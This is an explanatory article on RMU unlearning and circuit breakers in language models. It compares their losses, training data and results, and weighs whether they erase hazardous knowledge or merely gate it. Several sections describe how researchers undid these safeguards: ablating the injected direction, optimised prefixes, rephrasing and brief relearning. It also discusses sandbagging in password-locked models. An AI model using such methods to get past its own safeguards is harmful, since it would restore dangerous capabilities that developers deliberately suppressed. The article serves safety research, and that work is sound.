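# Do RMU and circuit breakers detect harmful content and then corrupt the model's activations?

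## How the two methods train a model to scramble its activations

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) and circuit breakers modify a language model so that it gives no useful help to someone who wants to do harm. Both use fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model a little further on a small body of chosen text. Ordinary safety training also uses fine-tuning, to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, but it targets the model's outputs, while RMU and circuit breakers target its activations, the internal numbers from which it computes those outputs. After the training, hazardous text moves the activations far from their normal values, and the model produces gibberish instead of an answer.

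The two methods come from overlapping groups of researchers. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presented RMU as a way to make a model "unlearn" knowledge that could help with biological attacks and cyberattacks. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to harmful output in general and named its training method representation rerouting (RR). Both groups wanted to defend against jailbreaks, the prompts and other manipulations that get a model past its refusal training. Refusal training leaves the dangerous ability intact, so an attacker who gets past it can use that ability. Researchers disagree about whether scrambling the activations removes the ability or only teaches the model to recognise a topic and then disrupt its own processing.

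### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens (short words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token, one at a time. It represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a series of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. This running vector is called the residual stream, and its values at a given layer are the token's activations at that layer. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token. Zephyr-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters and the usual test case for RMU, has 32 layers and vectors with 4,096 entries.

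Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so a word near the start of a prompt can affect everything the model computes after it. The MLP then processes each token separately. Each of its neurons has input weights, which determine the activation patterns it responds to, and output weights, which determine what it adds to the residual stream. Both methods rely on later layers having only the residual stream to work from. A large disturbance at an early layer reaches every layer above it, and those layers have never processed anything like it.

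A vector has a length, called its norm, and a direction. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors match, regardless of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are orthogonal (at right angles), and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

### The RMU loss

Training adjusts a model's weights in small steps to lower a number called the loss. RMU uses two collections of text, a forget set on which the activations should change and a retain set on which they should stay the same. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) write unlearning methods of this general kind as a weighted sum of two losses, one for each set. Without the retain set, the easiest way to lower the loss would be to corrupt the activations on all text.

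Let h(t) be the activation of token t at some chosen layer in the model under training, and h₀(t) the activation of the same token in a frozen copy of the original. Li and colleagues then define:

forget loss = average over tokens of ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

retain loss = average over tokens of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

total loss = forget loss + α · retain loss

The developer draws each entry of the vector u uniformly at random from between 0 and 1, scales u to length 1, and keeps it fixed during training. The number c sets the length of the target vector, c·u. The forget loss is the squared distance between a hazardous token's activation and this arbitrary target. Li and colleagues chose this target because their experiments suggested that long activations in the earlier layers are hard for later layers to process. The retain loss is the squared distance between a harmless token's activation and its value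 before training, and α sets the weight of this loss.

Both constants have to be large in practice. A code sketch on Bau Lab's course page *AI Safety* uses c = 6.5 and α = 1,200. The much larger α makes sense because a hazardous token's activations have to move far, while a harmless token's should hardly move. Even a small drift in the latter therefore has to be penalized heavily.

RMU edits very little of the model. Li and colleagues found it enough to compute the loss at a single layer and update that layer and the two before it. Arditi and Chughtai (2024), in *Unlearning via RMU Is Mostly Shallow*, examined the released Zephyr-7B version and its code. Its target layer is layer 7, so RMU edits layers 5, 6 and 7, and within them it changes only the output weights of the MLPs. An edited neuron therefore responds just as strongly as before to a given input activation, but it adds a different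 vector to the residual stream. Arditi and Chughtai also noticed that the released model has two target directions, one for biology and one for cybersecurity. Li and colleagues had trained on both subjects, alternating updates between biology text and cybersecurity text.

On 23 April 2024, this form of the method replaced a more complicated version that performed similarly, according to the RMU code's readme, as reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms. The older version was called CUT, and some copies of the paper still use that name. Other researchers have since varied the target. In Adaptive RMU, as Dang and colleagues describe it, the target's length is a fixed multiple of the norm of the token's original activation, so tokens with longer activations get longer targets. Dang and colleagues also tried their own variant, which adds a random vector to the original activation.

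### The representation rerouting loss

Zou and colleagues started from the RMU loss and found it awkward to use, because the length of the target needed extensive tuning. They also came to think that the random vector was unnecessary. If the aim is to make an activation as useless as possible to the process that leads to a harmful answer, one can train directly for that and ask the new activation to be orthogonal to the old one. With h(t) and h₀(t) as before:

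rerouting loss = ReLU( cosine similarity of h(t) and h₀(t) )

retain loss = ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0, so once the activation is at a right angle to its old direction, turning it further doesn't reduce the loss. The retain loss has the same purpose as in RMU, but uses the distance instead of the squared distance.

The weights on the two losses change over the course of training. At step s of a run of T steps,

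total loss = α(1 − s/2T) · rerouting loss + α(s/2T) · retain loss

For Meta's Llama-3-8B, Zou and colleagues set α to 10 and T to 150. The rerouting loss starts with a weight of 10 and the retain loss with almost no weight. The weights are 7.5 and 2.5 halfway through training, and 5 and 5 at the end. The early steps can therefore disrupt the activations with almost no constraint, while the later steps give more weight to preserving activations on harmless text. For Mistral-7B, the other model in their main experiments, they used the same schedule with α set to 5.

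The rerouting loss applies at layers 10 and 20, but the trainable weights are in every linear part of layers 0 to 20, so RR modifies much more of the network than RMU does. Zou and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small extra matrices alongside them. They report that this was more stable and preserved the model's abilities better than changing the original weights directly. Training still took little compute, with 150 steps of 16 examples each finishing in twenty minutes on one GPU.

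### One token in two dimensions

To see how the losses differ, suppose each token's activation has only two numbers, and a hazardous token's original activation is (3, 4), which has length 5.

For RMU, let u be the unit vector (0.8, 0.6) and let c be 10, so the target c·u is (8, 6). The activation (3, 4) differs from the target by 5 in the first coordinate and 2 in the second, so the forget loss starts at 25 + 4 = 29. The loss is 0 only at (8, 6). A different hazardous token, say one with an activation of (5, 0), has the same target.

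For RR, the loss starts at 1 because the activation hasn't changed yet, so its cosine similarity with the original, (3, 4), is 1. The loss falls to 0 if the activation moves to (−4, 3), which is at a right angle to the original because 3 × (−4) + 4 × 3 = 0. The loss is also 0 at (4, −3) and at (−40, 30), which is ten times as long as the original. It is 0 at (−3, −4) too, which points in the opposite direction, because the cosine there is −1 and ReLU turns it into 0. The token at (5, 0) is pushed away from its own original direction and could end up at (0, 5), far from the first token's activation.

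RMU trains activations on hazardous text toward one fixed vector, while RR only trains them away from their original direction. If training ever drove RMU's forget loss to zero, every hazardous token would have the same activation at the target layer. RR lets activations differ between tokens and doesn't constrain their length. Zou and colleagues observed that norms often rose dramatically on harmful text even though no term in their loss rewards this, so in practice the two methods may change activations in more similar ways than their formulas suggest.

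The toy case is misleading in one respect. RMU's target (8, 6) has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original (3, 4), so an activation could reach that target while the RR loss barely fell. This is unlikely with 4,096 dimensions, because a random direction in so large a space is usually nearly perpendicular to any given activation.

The retain losses penalize changes to the model's activations on harmless text. Suppose a harmless token also starts at (3, 4) and drifts to (3.1, 4). RMU multiplies the squared distance, 0.01, by α = 1,200, which gives a penalty of 12, a good part of the 29 at stake on the hazardous token. RR multiplies the distance itself, 0.1, by a final weight of 5 for Llama-3, which gives a penalty of 0.5, while the rerouting loss can contribute at most 5. Training settles where the retain loss balances the pressure to scramble, and this always leaves some damage to the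 activations on harmless text.

Zou and colleagues replaced the RR loss with the RMU loss while keeping the rest of their set-up, and the result depended on the model. On Llama-3, the RMU loss failed to converge. On Mistral, it defended better than RR, with harmful requests succeeding 2.8% of the time on average over six attacks, against 7.0% for RR. But it lowered quality more, scoring 7.1 against RR's 7.5 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction-following. They preferred RR for its stability and its balance between protection and quality, which is a weaker claim than that an orthogonal target protects better. They also suggest that activations could be sent in a meaningful direction, such as one associated with refusal or the end of the text, but left this for later work.

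### What the training data contain

The loss specifies how activations should change, and the training data determine on which text. RMU's forget set consists of documents about a subject. For biology, Li and colleagues collected the biomedical papers from PubMed that they had used as sources for their benchmark questions. For cybersecurity, they searched the code-sharing site GitHub and kept the passages most relevant to their questions. They kept the questions themselves out of training because they wanted a method that removes a whole area of knowledge after training on a limited sample of it. They did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the gain in safety would outweigh the loss of general ability.

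The retain set for RMU is Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Li and colleagues had also prepared retain sets close to the hazardous subjects, but they found that RMU performed better without them. They attributed this to relearning, in which training on text too similar to the forget set restores what RMU has just suppressed. The drawback is that training contrasts specialist papers with general encyclopedia articles, and includes no examples that teach the model where dangerous virology ends and ordinary virology begins.

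RR's forget set, which Zou and colleagues call the circuit breaker set, consists of harmful conversations. To build it, they prompted an uncensored language model to write short harmful requests and harmful answers across many categories. They discarded every example whose wording overlapped too much with the benchmark they planned to test on (a score above 0.3 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap between texts). The retain set contains ordinary instructional conversations from the UltraChat dataset, as well as XSTest, a collection made to test whether models refuse too much.

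Models that already refuse well need an additional kind of training example. Llama-3 declines most harmful requests, so an example that opens with such a request tends to put the model in its refusing state, and the activations that occur when it gives harmful help never appear. Zou and colleagues solved this by deleting the user's request and keeping the harmful answer. The model then processes the harmful text as if it had already begun to comply, and the rerouting loss can act on those activations. In their tests on Llama-3, adding these examples reduced average attack success from 5.8% to 2.5%.

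For Llama-3, the retain set also included examples of refusals, to preserve the model's existing refusal behaviour. Leaving these out reduced attack success further, to 0.6%, but made the model less capable. When a training example contains both the user's and the assistant's text, the rerouting loss covers both, so a harmful question alone can come to trigger the change in activations before the model writes anything.

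Both methods train a single set of weights to produce scrambled activations for one body of text and normal activations for another, without a classifier in the loss or a "hazardous" label given to the model. The model can do this only if it responds to some difference between the two bodies of text, but the developer does not specify which difference. For RMU, it could be anything that separates virology papers and hacking guides from Wikipedia, whether a handful of technical words or the meaning of whole passages. For RR, it could be anything that separates harmful conversations from harmless ones. The training design alone doesn't show what happens to the underlying knowledge.

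### Headline results as of 2024

Li and colleagues tested RMU on a benchmark they built, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). Its multiple-choice questions cover biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and each has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Experts wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000. The questions test knowledge that precedes, is closely related to or forms part of dangerous knowledge. The experts removed sensitive material because a public test containing weapons information would itself be a hazard. *The WMDP Benchmark* lists 4,157 questions in one copy of the paper and 3,668 in its abstract for the 2024 ICML conference. To check that a model stays useful, Li and colleagues used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects.

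Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, measured the released RMU version of Zephyr-7B independently. Accuracy on the biology questions fell from 64.4% to 29.9%, five points above guessing, and MMLU slipped from 58.1% to 57.1%. Li and colleagues' own figures are close to these, and they cover two larger models as well:

| Model | WMDP biology, before → after | WMDP cybersecurity, before → after | MMLU, before → after |
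|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Three older unlearning methods did much worse on Zephyr-7B. SCRUB, the best of them on biology, left biology accuracy at 43.8% and lowered the MMLU score by seven points.

Both teams counted as the model's answer whichever letter from A to D it rated most probable. Even a badly damaged model rates one letter highest, so a score near 25% shows that its outputs no longer carry the right answer, but the weights may still contain it. The damage is more obvious in free conversation. When Arditi and Chughtai asked the RMU model a question about influenza, it returned the word "The" twice amid a long run of blank lines. The small average change on MMLU can also hide a steep fall in one or two of its 57 subjects.

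RMU is still a standard baseline, but it is no longer the strongest method on this measure. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses WMDP and Wikitext in much the same way and compares its method with RMU on Zephyr-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5B. On both models, its method reaches lower WMDP accuracy than RMU and a slightly higher MMLU score.

Circuit breakers target harmful output of every sort, so they need a different kind of test. Zou and colleagues used HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and of attacks meant to get models to fulfil them. They had a language model trained as a judge decide whether each reply did what the request asked, and they checked its verdicts by hand. Averaged over ten conditions, the attack success rate (the share of requests that the model fulfilled) fell from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral-7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama-3-8B. Mistral's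 score on MT-Bench went from 7.60 to 7.53, and Llama-3's from 8.05 to 8.00.

These averages combine ten very different conditions. One is a plain request with no attack, on which Mistral complied 57.8% of the time before the training and 4.9% after it. Llama-3 already resisted most attacks that work through the wording of a prompt. Two thirds of its original average comes from three conditions in which the attacker has more control than an ordinary user: writing the beginning of the model's reply, optimising the numerical form of the input directly, and steering the activations as the model runs. These attacks succeeded between 80% and 91% of the time against the original Llama-3 and between 3% and 10% against the version with circuit breakers. After training, Mistral was most vulnerable to PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, which still worked 23.3%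 of the time.

Zou and colleagues applied the same training in two other settings. In a version of Mistral that also accepts images, images altered to provoke harmful replies succeeded in 91.0% of cases before the training and 14.3% after. They also tested Llama-3 as an agent that can call functions, such as one that sends an email, on 100 harmful requests. When they forced the model to begin with a function call, it carried out 82 of the requests before the training and 14 after. Its score on a public test of function calling rose slightly, from 74.8 to 76.0.

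The results come from the developers themselves. The model had not trained against the test attacks, but the developers chose its training settings by looking at attack cases from the validation set of the same benchmark, HarmBench. Zou and colleagues also limited their claims to single-turn conversations, in which the attacker sends one message and gets one reply.

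## The case that the model detects a topic and then corrupts itself

On one account, RMU and circuit breakers leave the dangerous knowledge in the model and add a mechanism that corrupts its processing whenever the topic comes up. Li and colleagues, who developed RMU, wrote that because the method changes only three layers, it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". Łucki and colleagues describe RMU as adding persistent noise to the residual stream once the model detects a hazardous context. Dang and colleagues compare this kind of unlearning to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour activated by a particular trigger in the input.

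### What the losses reward

RMU's training loss can be lower for a model that keeps all its hazardous knowledge than for one that has lost it. Suppose a perfect topic classifier were added to Zephyr-7B at layer 7, and it replaced each token's activation with the target vector c·u on hazardous text and did nothing on other text. Both RMU losses would be zero, their minimum, although every weight that encodes a fact about viruses would be unchanged. If Zephyr-7B instead lost every hazardous fact but was otherwise unchanged, it would still produce much the same layer 7 activations as the original when reading a virology paper. Those activations are far from c·u, so its forget loss would be about as high as before training.

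The rerouting loss is also lower for the classifier than for the forgetful model. A classifier that turns activations by 90 degrees on harmful text has a loss of 0. The forgetful model's activations keep roughly their original direction, so its loss is close to 1. Neither method's loss includes a term for what the model can answer.

This argument shows which models the losses would accept, and it leaves open which one training finds. Many sets of weights give a low loss, and some of them may have lost the knowledge as well. But the restrictions on RMU's training make a detector the easy solution. Training can't touch 29 of Zephyr-7B's 32 layers, so any fact that those layers encode stays where it was. In the other three it can change only MLP output weights. Write nᵢ(x) for how strongly neuron i responds to a text x and wᵢ for its output weights, so that the neuron adds nᵢ(x)·wᵢ to the residual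 stream. Suppose that training adds a multiple of the target direction, sᵢ·u, to each wᵢ. The residual stream then changes by

(s₁n₁(x) + s₂n₂(x) + …) · u

which is one fixed direction times a number that depends on the text. A neuron that responds to virology papers and hardly ever to Wikipedia articles can have a large sᵢ at almost no cost in retain loss. Such neurons are ready-made detectors, and training only has to alter what they write.

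Arditi and Chughtai sum up the resulting behaviour as injecting a large random vector in hazardous contexts and otherwise doing nothing. In symbols:

a′ = a + g(x) · c·u

Here a is a token's activation in the original model, a′ is its activation after RMU, and g(x) is a gate whose value is near 1 on hazardous text and near 0 elsewhere. The formula is an idealisation, because a real gate is a sum over thousands of neurons and can take any value in between. The formula also differs from RMU's training target, which is c·u alone. A model that followed the formula exactly would still have a forget loss of ‖a‖², and to remove that loss, training would have to cancel a as well as add c·u. Training does push in that direction. In layer 7, a training step on a hazardous token changes an active neuron's output weights in proportion to c·u − h, where h is the token's current activation, so each step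 adds some of the target and subtracts some of the current activation. The random-vector variant that Dang and colleagues tried fits the formula exactly, because its target is a plus a random vector.

If RMU adds a vector to the original activation, subtracting that vector would recover the activation. If RMU replaces the activation instead, later layers no longer receive the information it held, and removing the vector wouldn't restore it.

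### The test on Zephyr-7B

Arditi and Chughtai ran that test in July 2024, in a few days of work on one pair of models, Zephyr-7B and its released RMU version. They gave both a handful of hazardous prompts and compared the activations at the last token of each prompt. The activations diverged sharply at the start of layer 8, just after RMU's target layer, and the norm of the RMU model's activations jumped at the same point. Its answers to biology and cybersecurity questions were gibberish, and it answered a question about processor design and software exploits with unconnected words.

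They then estimated the injected vector using difference in means, averaging each model's activations over a set of hazardous prompts and subtracting the original model's average from the RMU model's. Averaging tends to cancel whatever varies from prompt to prompt, leaving what RMU adds every time. Because the model has separate targets for biology and cybersecurity, they extracted two directions and used both at once.

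With û for an estimated direction, scaled to length 1, directional ablation subtracts from every activation its component along û:

a″ = a′ − (a′·û)û

If the gate formula held exactly and û equalled u, this would give

a″ = a − (a·u)u

Both g and c have dropped out, so the ablation doesn't require knowing when the gate opens or how large the added vector is. The result is the original activation minus its small component along u.

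After the ablation, the RMU model again wrote coherent sentences on hazardous prompts, and its activations became similar to the original model's in both direction and norm, much as the formula predicts. This is evidence that RMU adds c·u to the original activations rather than replacing them, because if it had replaced them, the ablation would have left almost nothing.

The ablated model's answers still differed from the original model's. On the influenza question that had drawn mostly blank lines from the RMU model, the original model named a specific mutation, while the ablated model wrote a fluent sentence saying that no such mutation was known. On WMDP, ablation recovered about 71% of the accuracy lost to RMU in biology and about 45% in cybersecurity. Łucki and colleagues report a biology score of 54.2% after ablation, about ten points below the original model's. The cybersecurity loss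 was much smaller to begin with. RMU lowered accuracy there by about 16 points in Li and colleagues' results, so a 45% recovery is only about seven points.

Arditi and Chughtai concluded that RMU works through two mechanisms. The shallow one adds a junk vector to the residual stream, and anyone who can edit the model's activations can undo it. The deeper one keeps some of the knowledge inaccessible even after the junk vector is removed. They suggested that this happens because RMU repurposes neurons, so that a neuron that used to contribute something useful in virology contexts now writes the junk vector instead. Their preliminary experiments on this idea were inconclusive. In the comments under their post, one of RMU's developers wondered whether the method should still count as unlearning, and thought that "circuit breaking" might describe it better.

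The missing ten points in biology may also be partly due to the method, which estimated a single direction at the last token and removed it at every layer. This is crude, because the disturbance may change as it passes through later layers. When Łucki and colleagues ablated a separate direction at each layer instead, biology accuracy rose to 64.7%, level with the original model. The damage that looked deep in the first experiment could therefore also be undone without retraining, at least as measured by multiple-choice questions.

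### Why a large foreign vector produces gibberish

Before each attention and MLP step, a model like Zephyr-7B rescales the input vector to a standard length. Suppose a token's original activation has length 5 and RMU adds a vector of length 50 at right angles to it. The sum has a length of about 50.2. Scaled back down to 5, it consists almost entirely of the added vector, and the original content is about a tenth of its former size. The differences in content that later layers learned to use during pretraining are therefore about a tenth as large. Those layers also receive almost the same vector for every hazardous token, so attention has little basis for telling one word from another.

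Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, made this precise for an idealised RMU model. They assumed that every token of a hazardous text has the activation c·u + ε at the target layer, where ε is a small random error. Let f stand for all the layers above, and let W be the matrix that turns the last layer's output into a score for each possible next token. The scores are then approximately

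W·f(c·u) + W·J·ε

where J is the derivative of f at c·u. The first term is the same for every hazardous prompt, and the second is noise, so the question no longer affects the answer. The authors infer that the model has low confidence in every candidate token, and hence gives wrong or nonsensical replies. The assumption is stronger than the ablation results support. If the original activation survives under the added vector, then ε is the original content, faint but informative, and not random error.

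The same paper helps explain why RMU edits an early layer. The researchers added a fixed noise vector to the average activation on forget-set text in Zephyr-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and measured how much each later layer's output changed. Sensitivity fell with depth, so later layers need a larger disturbance to do the same damage. Activations in later layers can also have a larger norm than the target vector, and when they do, RMU's forget loss doesn't converge. As a result, RMU worked less well in the middle and later layers.

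Gibberish is odd behaviour for a model that has only lost its knowledge of a subject. Łucki and colleagues describe the ideal outcome of unlearning as a model indistinguishable from one retrained without the unwanted data. A model that had never read a virology paper would guess or make something up in ordinary sentences rather than print blank lines. The gibberish is therefore good evidence that something is disrupting the model's processing, but it doesn't show whether the knowledge is still there, because the disruption would hide that either way.

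Tests of the model's activations have the same difficulty. Li and colleagues trained linear probes to read the right answers to WMDP questions from the RMU models' activations, and at every layer the probes did only slightly better than chance. They took this as a sign that RMU does more than mask the knowledge. Łucki and colleagues got a similar result with the logit lens, which converts intermediate activations directly into scores for the next token. Its accuracy was 31.8% at the best layer. But even in the original Zephyr-7B, the logit lens can decode correct answers only at around layer 19, twelve layers after the point where RMU adds the foreign vector. If the layers in between can't process what they receive, the answer never forms, and no probe will find it, even if the weights still hold the fact.

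The model can also regain coherence without regaining its knowledge. Łucki and colleagues optimised prefixes to keep the RMU model from reacting to the question that followed. Some prefixes restored fluent conversation but left many answers wrong, and those that recovered most of the multiple-choice accuracy did not always make the model usable for conversation. Arditi and Chughtai were right to run WMDP even after seeing coherent sentences, because fluency and knowledge need separate measurements.

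### How far the account carries over to circuit breakers

The gate formula needs a change before it fits representation rerouting. Because RR sets no common target, the fixed vector c·u has to give way to one that varies with the token:

a′ = a + g(x) · d(x)

RMU needs a fixed vector. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, trained Zephyr-7B toward its original activations plus a random vector. With one vector throughout training, WMDP accuracy fell from 54.4% to 26.5%, and the cosine similarity between original and new activations on WMDP was 0.11. When they drew a new vector at every step, accuracy stayed at 53.1% and the similarity at 0.98. This kind of training settles near the average of its targets, and random vectors pointing in all directions average to zero. Zou and colleagues found that drawing a new vector at every step failed when the vectors were centred on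 zero but worked when all their entries were positive, which gives them a nonzero average. The rerouting loss avoids this problem because it only needs activations to move away from their original direction, and that movement can differ for each token.

Circuit breakers also seem to detect harmful content and then change the model's activations. Zou and colleagues gave Llama-3 the opening of a harmful reply and compared its activations with and without circuit breakers. The activations were nearly the same at layer 5, but their cosine similarity and norms changed dramatically from layer 10, the first layer at which the training method, representation rerouting (RR), computes its loss. They concluded that the activations alone show when a circuit breaker has been triggered, and proposed using this to stop the reply and show the user a message.

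"Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers" doesn't describe its method, representation rerouting (RR), as detection. It contrasts RR with classifying whether an attack is present, and argues that circuit breakers disrupt the steps by which a model arrives at a harmful output, whatever prompt started them. The detection account can accept most of this, because RR still has to respond to something that distinguishes harmful cases. The account holds whether that is a word in the prompt or a state the model enters while writing a harmful answer, but the difference greatly affects how easily an attacker can avoid the trigger.

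Experiments with artificial triggers show that the mechanism depends little on harm. To study sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do, researchers build password-locked models, which answer correctly only when the prompt contains a password. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) adds circuit breaking to such a model, so that its activations also differ when the password is absent. The trigger is then the absence of an arbitrary string. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) calls the ability in such a model "gated, not destroyed". With the password, accuracy was within 0.04 of what the unlocked model could reach, and removing the weights that RR had added restored the plain password lock. None of the fixed activation edits the paper tested could undo the rerouting,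 as expected if d(x) varies.

A password lock is a favorable case for the detection account, however, because the model must still answer correctly when given the password, so training has to preserve the ability. An ordinary RR or RMU retain set doesn't require the model to stay good at weapons-related virology. RR also edits far more layers than RMU, so it could damage knowledge in more places. Removing a single direction showed that part of RMU's effect was shallow, but RR has no single direction that can be removed. This makes RR harder to assess, because the same test can't show that its effect is shallow, and the test's failure wouldn't be evidence that the knowledge is gone.

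### A gate that leaks

In the idealised formula, g is close to 0 on harmless text. If the model works this way, the choice of vector should make no difference on harmless text, because the model would almost never add it there. *Beyond forgetting* tested this, though for a different purpose. It kept RMU's forget and retain sets but replaced the random vector with a meaningful one. For truthfulness, for example, it trained a small classifier to separate the original model's activations on true answers from those on false answers, and used the classifier's weights as the vector. It then tested the resulting models on benchmarks unrelated to biological weapons or hacking.

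The choice of vector changed the results a lot. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, Zephyr-7B's accuracy on questions with one right answer was 39.0% before training, 38.4% after training with a random vector and 44.9% after training with the truthfulness vector. With a vector for positive sentiment, the share of negative sentences it labelled correctly fell from 82.5% to 43.9%. Llama-3-8B refused 3.8% of a set of harmless instructions before training, 4.8% after training with a random vector and all of them after training with a vector associated with refusal.

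A small leak in the gate could explain the milder effects. If g is 0.05 on an ordinary question, the model adds a faint copy of the vector. If the vector is random, this probably has little effect, because a random direction is unlikely to resemble any direction the model uses. Dang and colleagues prove a bound that implies that, for vectors of 4,096 entries, a random direction has at most about a 1.2% chance of having a cosine similarity beyond ±0.05 with a given concept. A faint copy of a meaningful vector could change an answer. On this reading, RMU's gate also leaks, but the random vector makes the leak hard to see.

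A small nonzero g on harmless text can't explain why the model refuses every harmless instruction. A likelier reason is that the retain set was Wikitext. The retain loss holds g near zero on encyclopedia articles, but a short request to an assistant resembles neither an encyclopedia article nor a virology paper, so nothing in training fixes g there, and it may be large. In some cases, random vectors also did harm on ordinary text. One Mistral-7B model trained with a random vector gave an answer that was neither "positive" nor "negative" to 93.2% of positive sentences. The random-vector model tested on negative sentences did so for only 0.5%, but it also had a different MMLU score, so the damage probably varies between training runs.

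The gate is still real, because the damage is far from uniform. In the same study, adding a concept vector to the activations on all text, in a model that hadn't been through unlearning training, changed its behaviour on TruthfulQA but couldn't lower WMDP accuracy without also lowering MMLU. Training with the truthfulness vector lowered Zephyr-7B's WMDP accuracy from 54.4% to 28.2% and its MMLU score by only 3.5 points. The damage is therefore selective because the model learned when to add the vector. The paper acknowledges that its method may be "superficial masking" and doesn't claim that it erases anything. These results weaken the claim that the gate draws a sharp line between hazardous text and everything else, but they don't count against the idea that the model first recognises a topic and then corrupts its activations.

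### What each view predicts

If the model detects a topic, some feature of the text must trigger the corruption. A hazardous question without that feature should get a competent answer, and a harmless sentence with it should produce gibberish. If the knowledge has instead been removed, the wording of a question should hardly matter, because rephrasing it can't supply a fact the model lacks.

The two views also differ on where errors should appear. A detector can act only after its trigger appears, so the model's output should be normal up to some token and break down after it, even in words that require no special knowledge. A model that lacks facts should write fluently throughout and go wrong wherever it needs a fact it doesn't have, probably by inventing one.

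A model should do somewhat worse on neighbouring subjects whether it has lost knowledge or corrupts its activations when it detects the topic, so a lower score on harmless virology questions doesn't show which has happened. A model that has lost knowledge should fail questions whose answers depend on the missing facts. A model with a detector should also fail questions that merely mention the topic, such as how many vials of vaccine fit in a crate, which takes only arithmetic. *Beyond forgetting* adds that a poorly constrained detector can affect text unrelated to the topic.

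If the detection view is right, the ability should return without anyone supplying hazardous information. Subtracting the vector, keeping the gate shut or briefly retraining on unrelated text should be enough. For RMU, though not for RR, the view also predicts that a few directions will account for most of the recovery. If the removal view is right, the model has to learn the material again, about as slowly as a model that never knew it, and facts missing from the new training data should stay missing. Arditi and Chughtai's two-part account lies between these views. It implies that a large part of the ability should come back almost at once and the rest only with relearning, which leaves the size of each part in dispute.

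## The case that knowledge is removed, and what recovery tests show

According to the removal view, a model trained with RMU or RR no longer has the hazardous ability, or has much less of it, and the gibberish is a side effect of the loss. The evidence for this view comes mostly from attempts to find the knowledge by looking for right answers in the model's intermediate layers, rewording the questions or subtracting the injected vector. Each time, some or all of the knowledge stayed missing. Most of the evidence against the view comes from recovery tests, in which researchers edit or briefly retrain the model and then measure how much of its old score returns.

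### Looking for answers inside the model

The logit lens scores the possible next tokens at an intermediate layer, skipping the later layers. On a multiple-choice question, the researcher compares the scores for A, B, C and D and takes the highest as the model's answer at that layer. If training had only suppressed the answer in the final layers, the correct letter should still score highest at an earlier layer.

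Łucki and colleagues applied the lens after every layer of Zephyr-7B, using the WMDP biology questions. At its best layer, the original model scored 66.2% and the RMU model 31.8%. The original model scores 64.4% in normal use. For comparison, they trained another copy of Zephyr-7B to prefer refusals to right answers on the same subjects, using direct preference optimization (DPO), a common safety-training method. That model scored 48.2% with the lens. The DPO model therefore seems to work out many answers that it declines to give, while the RMU model doesn't seem to work them out.

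RMU's loss rewards this result. As *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) shows, the forget loss splits into two parts:

forget loss = ‖m − c·u‖² + average over tokens of ‖h(t) − m‖²

Here m is the average activation over all the hazardous tokens. The first part is the distance from m to the target, and the second is the spread of the activations around m. If two tokens have activations (7, 6) and (9, 6) and the target is (8, 6), the first part is 0 and the second is 1. To bring the loss to zero, training must move both activations to (8, 6). The paper proves that a low forget loss limits how much the activations can depend on the next token. A lens or a probe relies on differences between activations, so it has less to detect as RMU gets closer to its goal.

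However, failing to find knowledge in a model's activations is weak evidence that it is gone from the weights. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that probes fail on RMU models even though other researchers have jailbroken these models.

Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, tested models trained with eight different methods on rephrased and translated WMDP biology questions. The changes made no significant difference to the scores of the RMU and RR models, but one of them brought the score of a model trained with another method, ELM, back to 57.3%. Jang and colleagues describe RMU as robust removal of knowledge. This is the best evidence for the removal view that covers RR as well as RMU, because the same rewordings did expose hidden knowledge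 in the ELM model.

Jang and colleagues' breakdown of the RMU model's answers fits the removal view less well. Only 40% of the answers were a single letter from A to D, and about 40% of those were right, well above the 25% expected from guessing. They gave every other answer the guessing score, for a total of roughly 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 25% = 31%. That total is close to chance, but it combines letter answers that beat chance with other answers that were scored as guesses. One explanation is that the model could still answer when its activations were less corrupted. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, had also reported more success with prompts. In their tests of RMU and another method, LLMU, worked examples or simple rephrasing sometimes raised accuracy more than tenfold, although Łucki and colleagues describe the amount recovered as moderate.

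### The neurons that write the injected vector

When Arditi and Chughtai ablated the injected vector, about 29% of the lost score in biology and 55% in cybersecurity did not return, which can also be cited as evidence that knowledge is removed. They suggest that RMU repurposes neurons, which would explain the remaining loss, because a neuron that responds to virology text presumably did something useful on that text before it began to write the injected vector.

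Training changes the output weights wᵢ of such a neuron to

wᵢ + sᵢ·u + rᵢ

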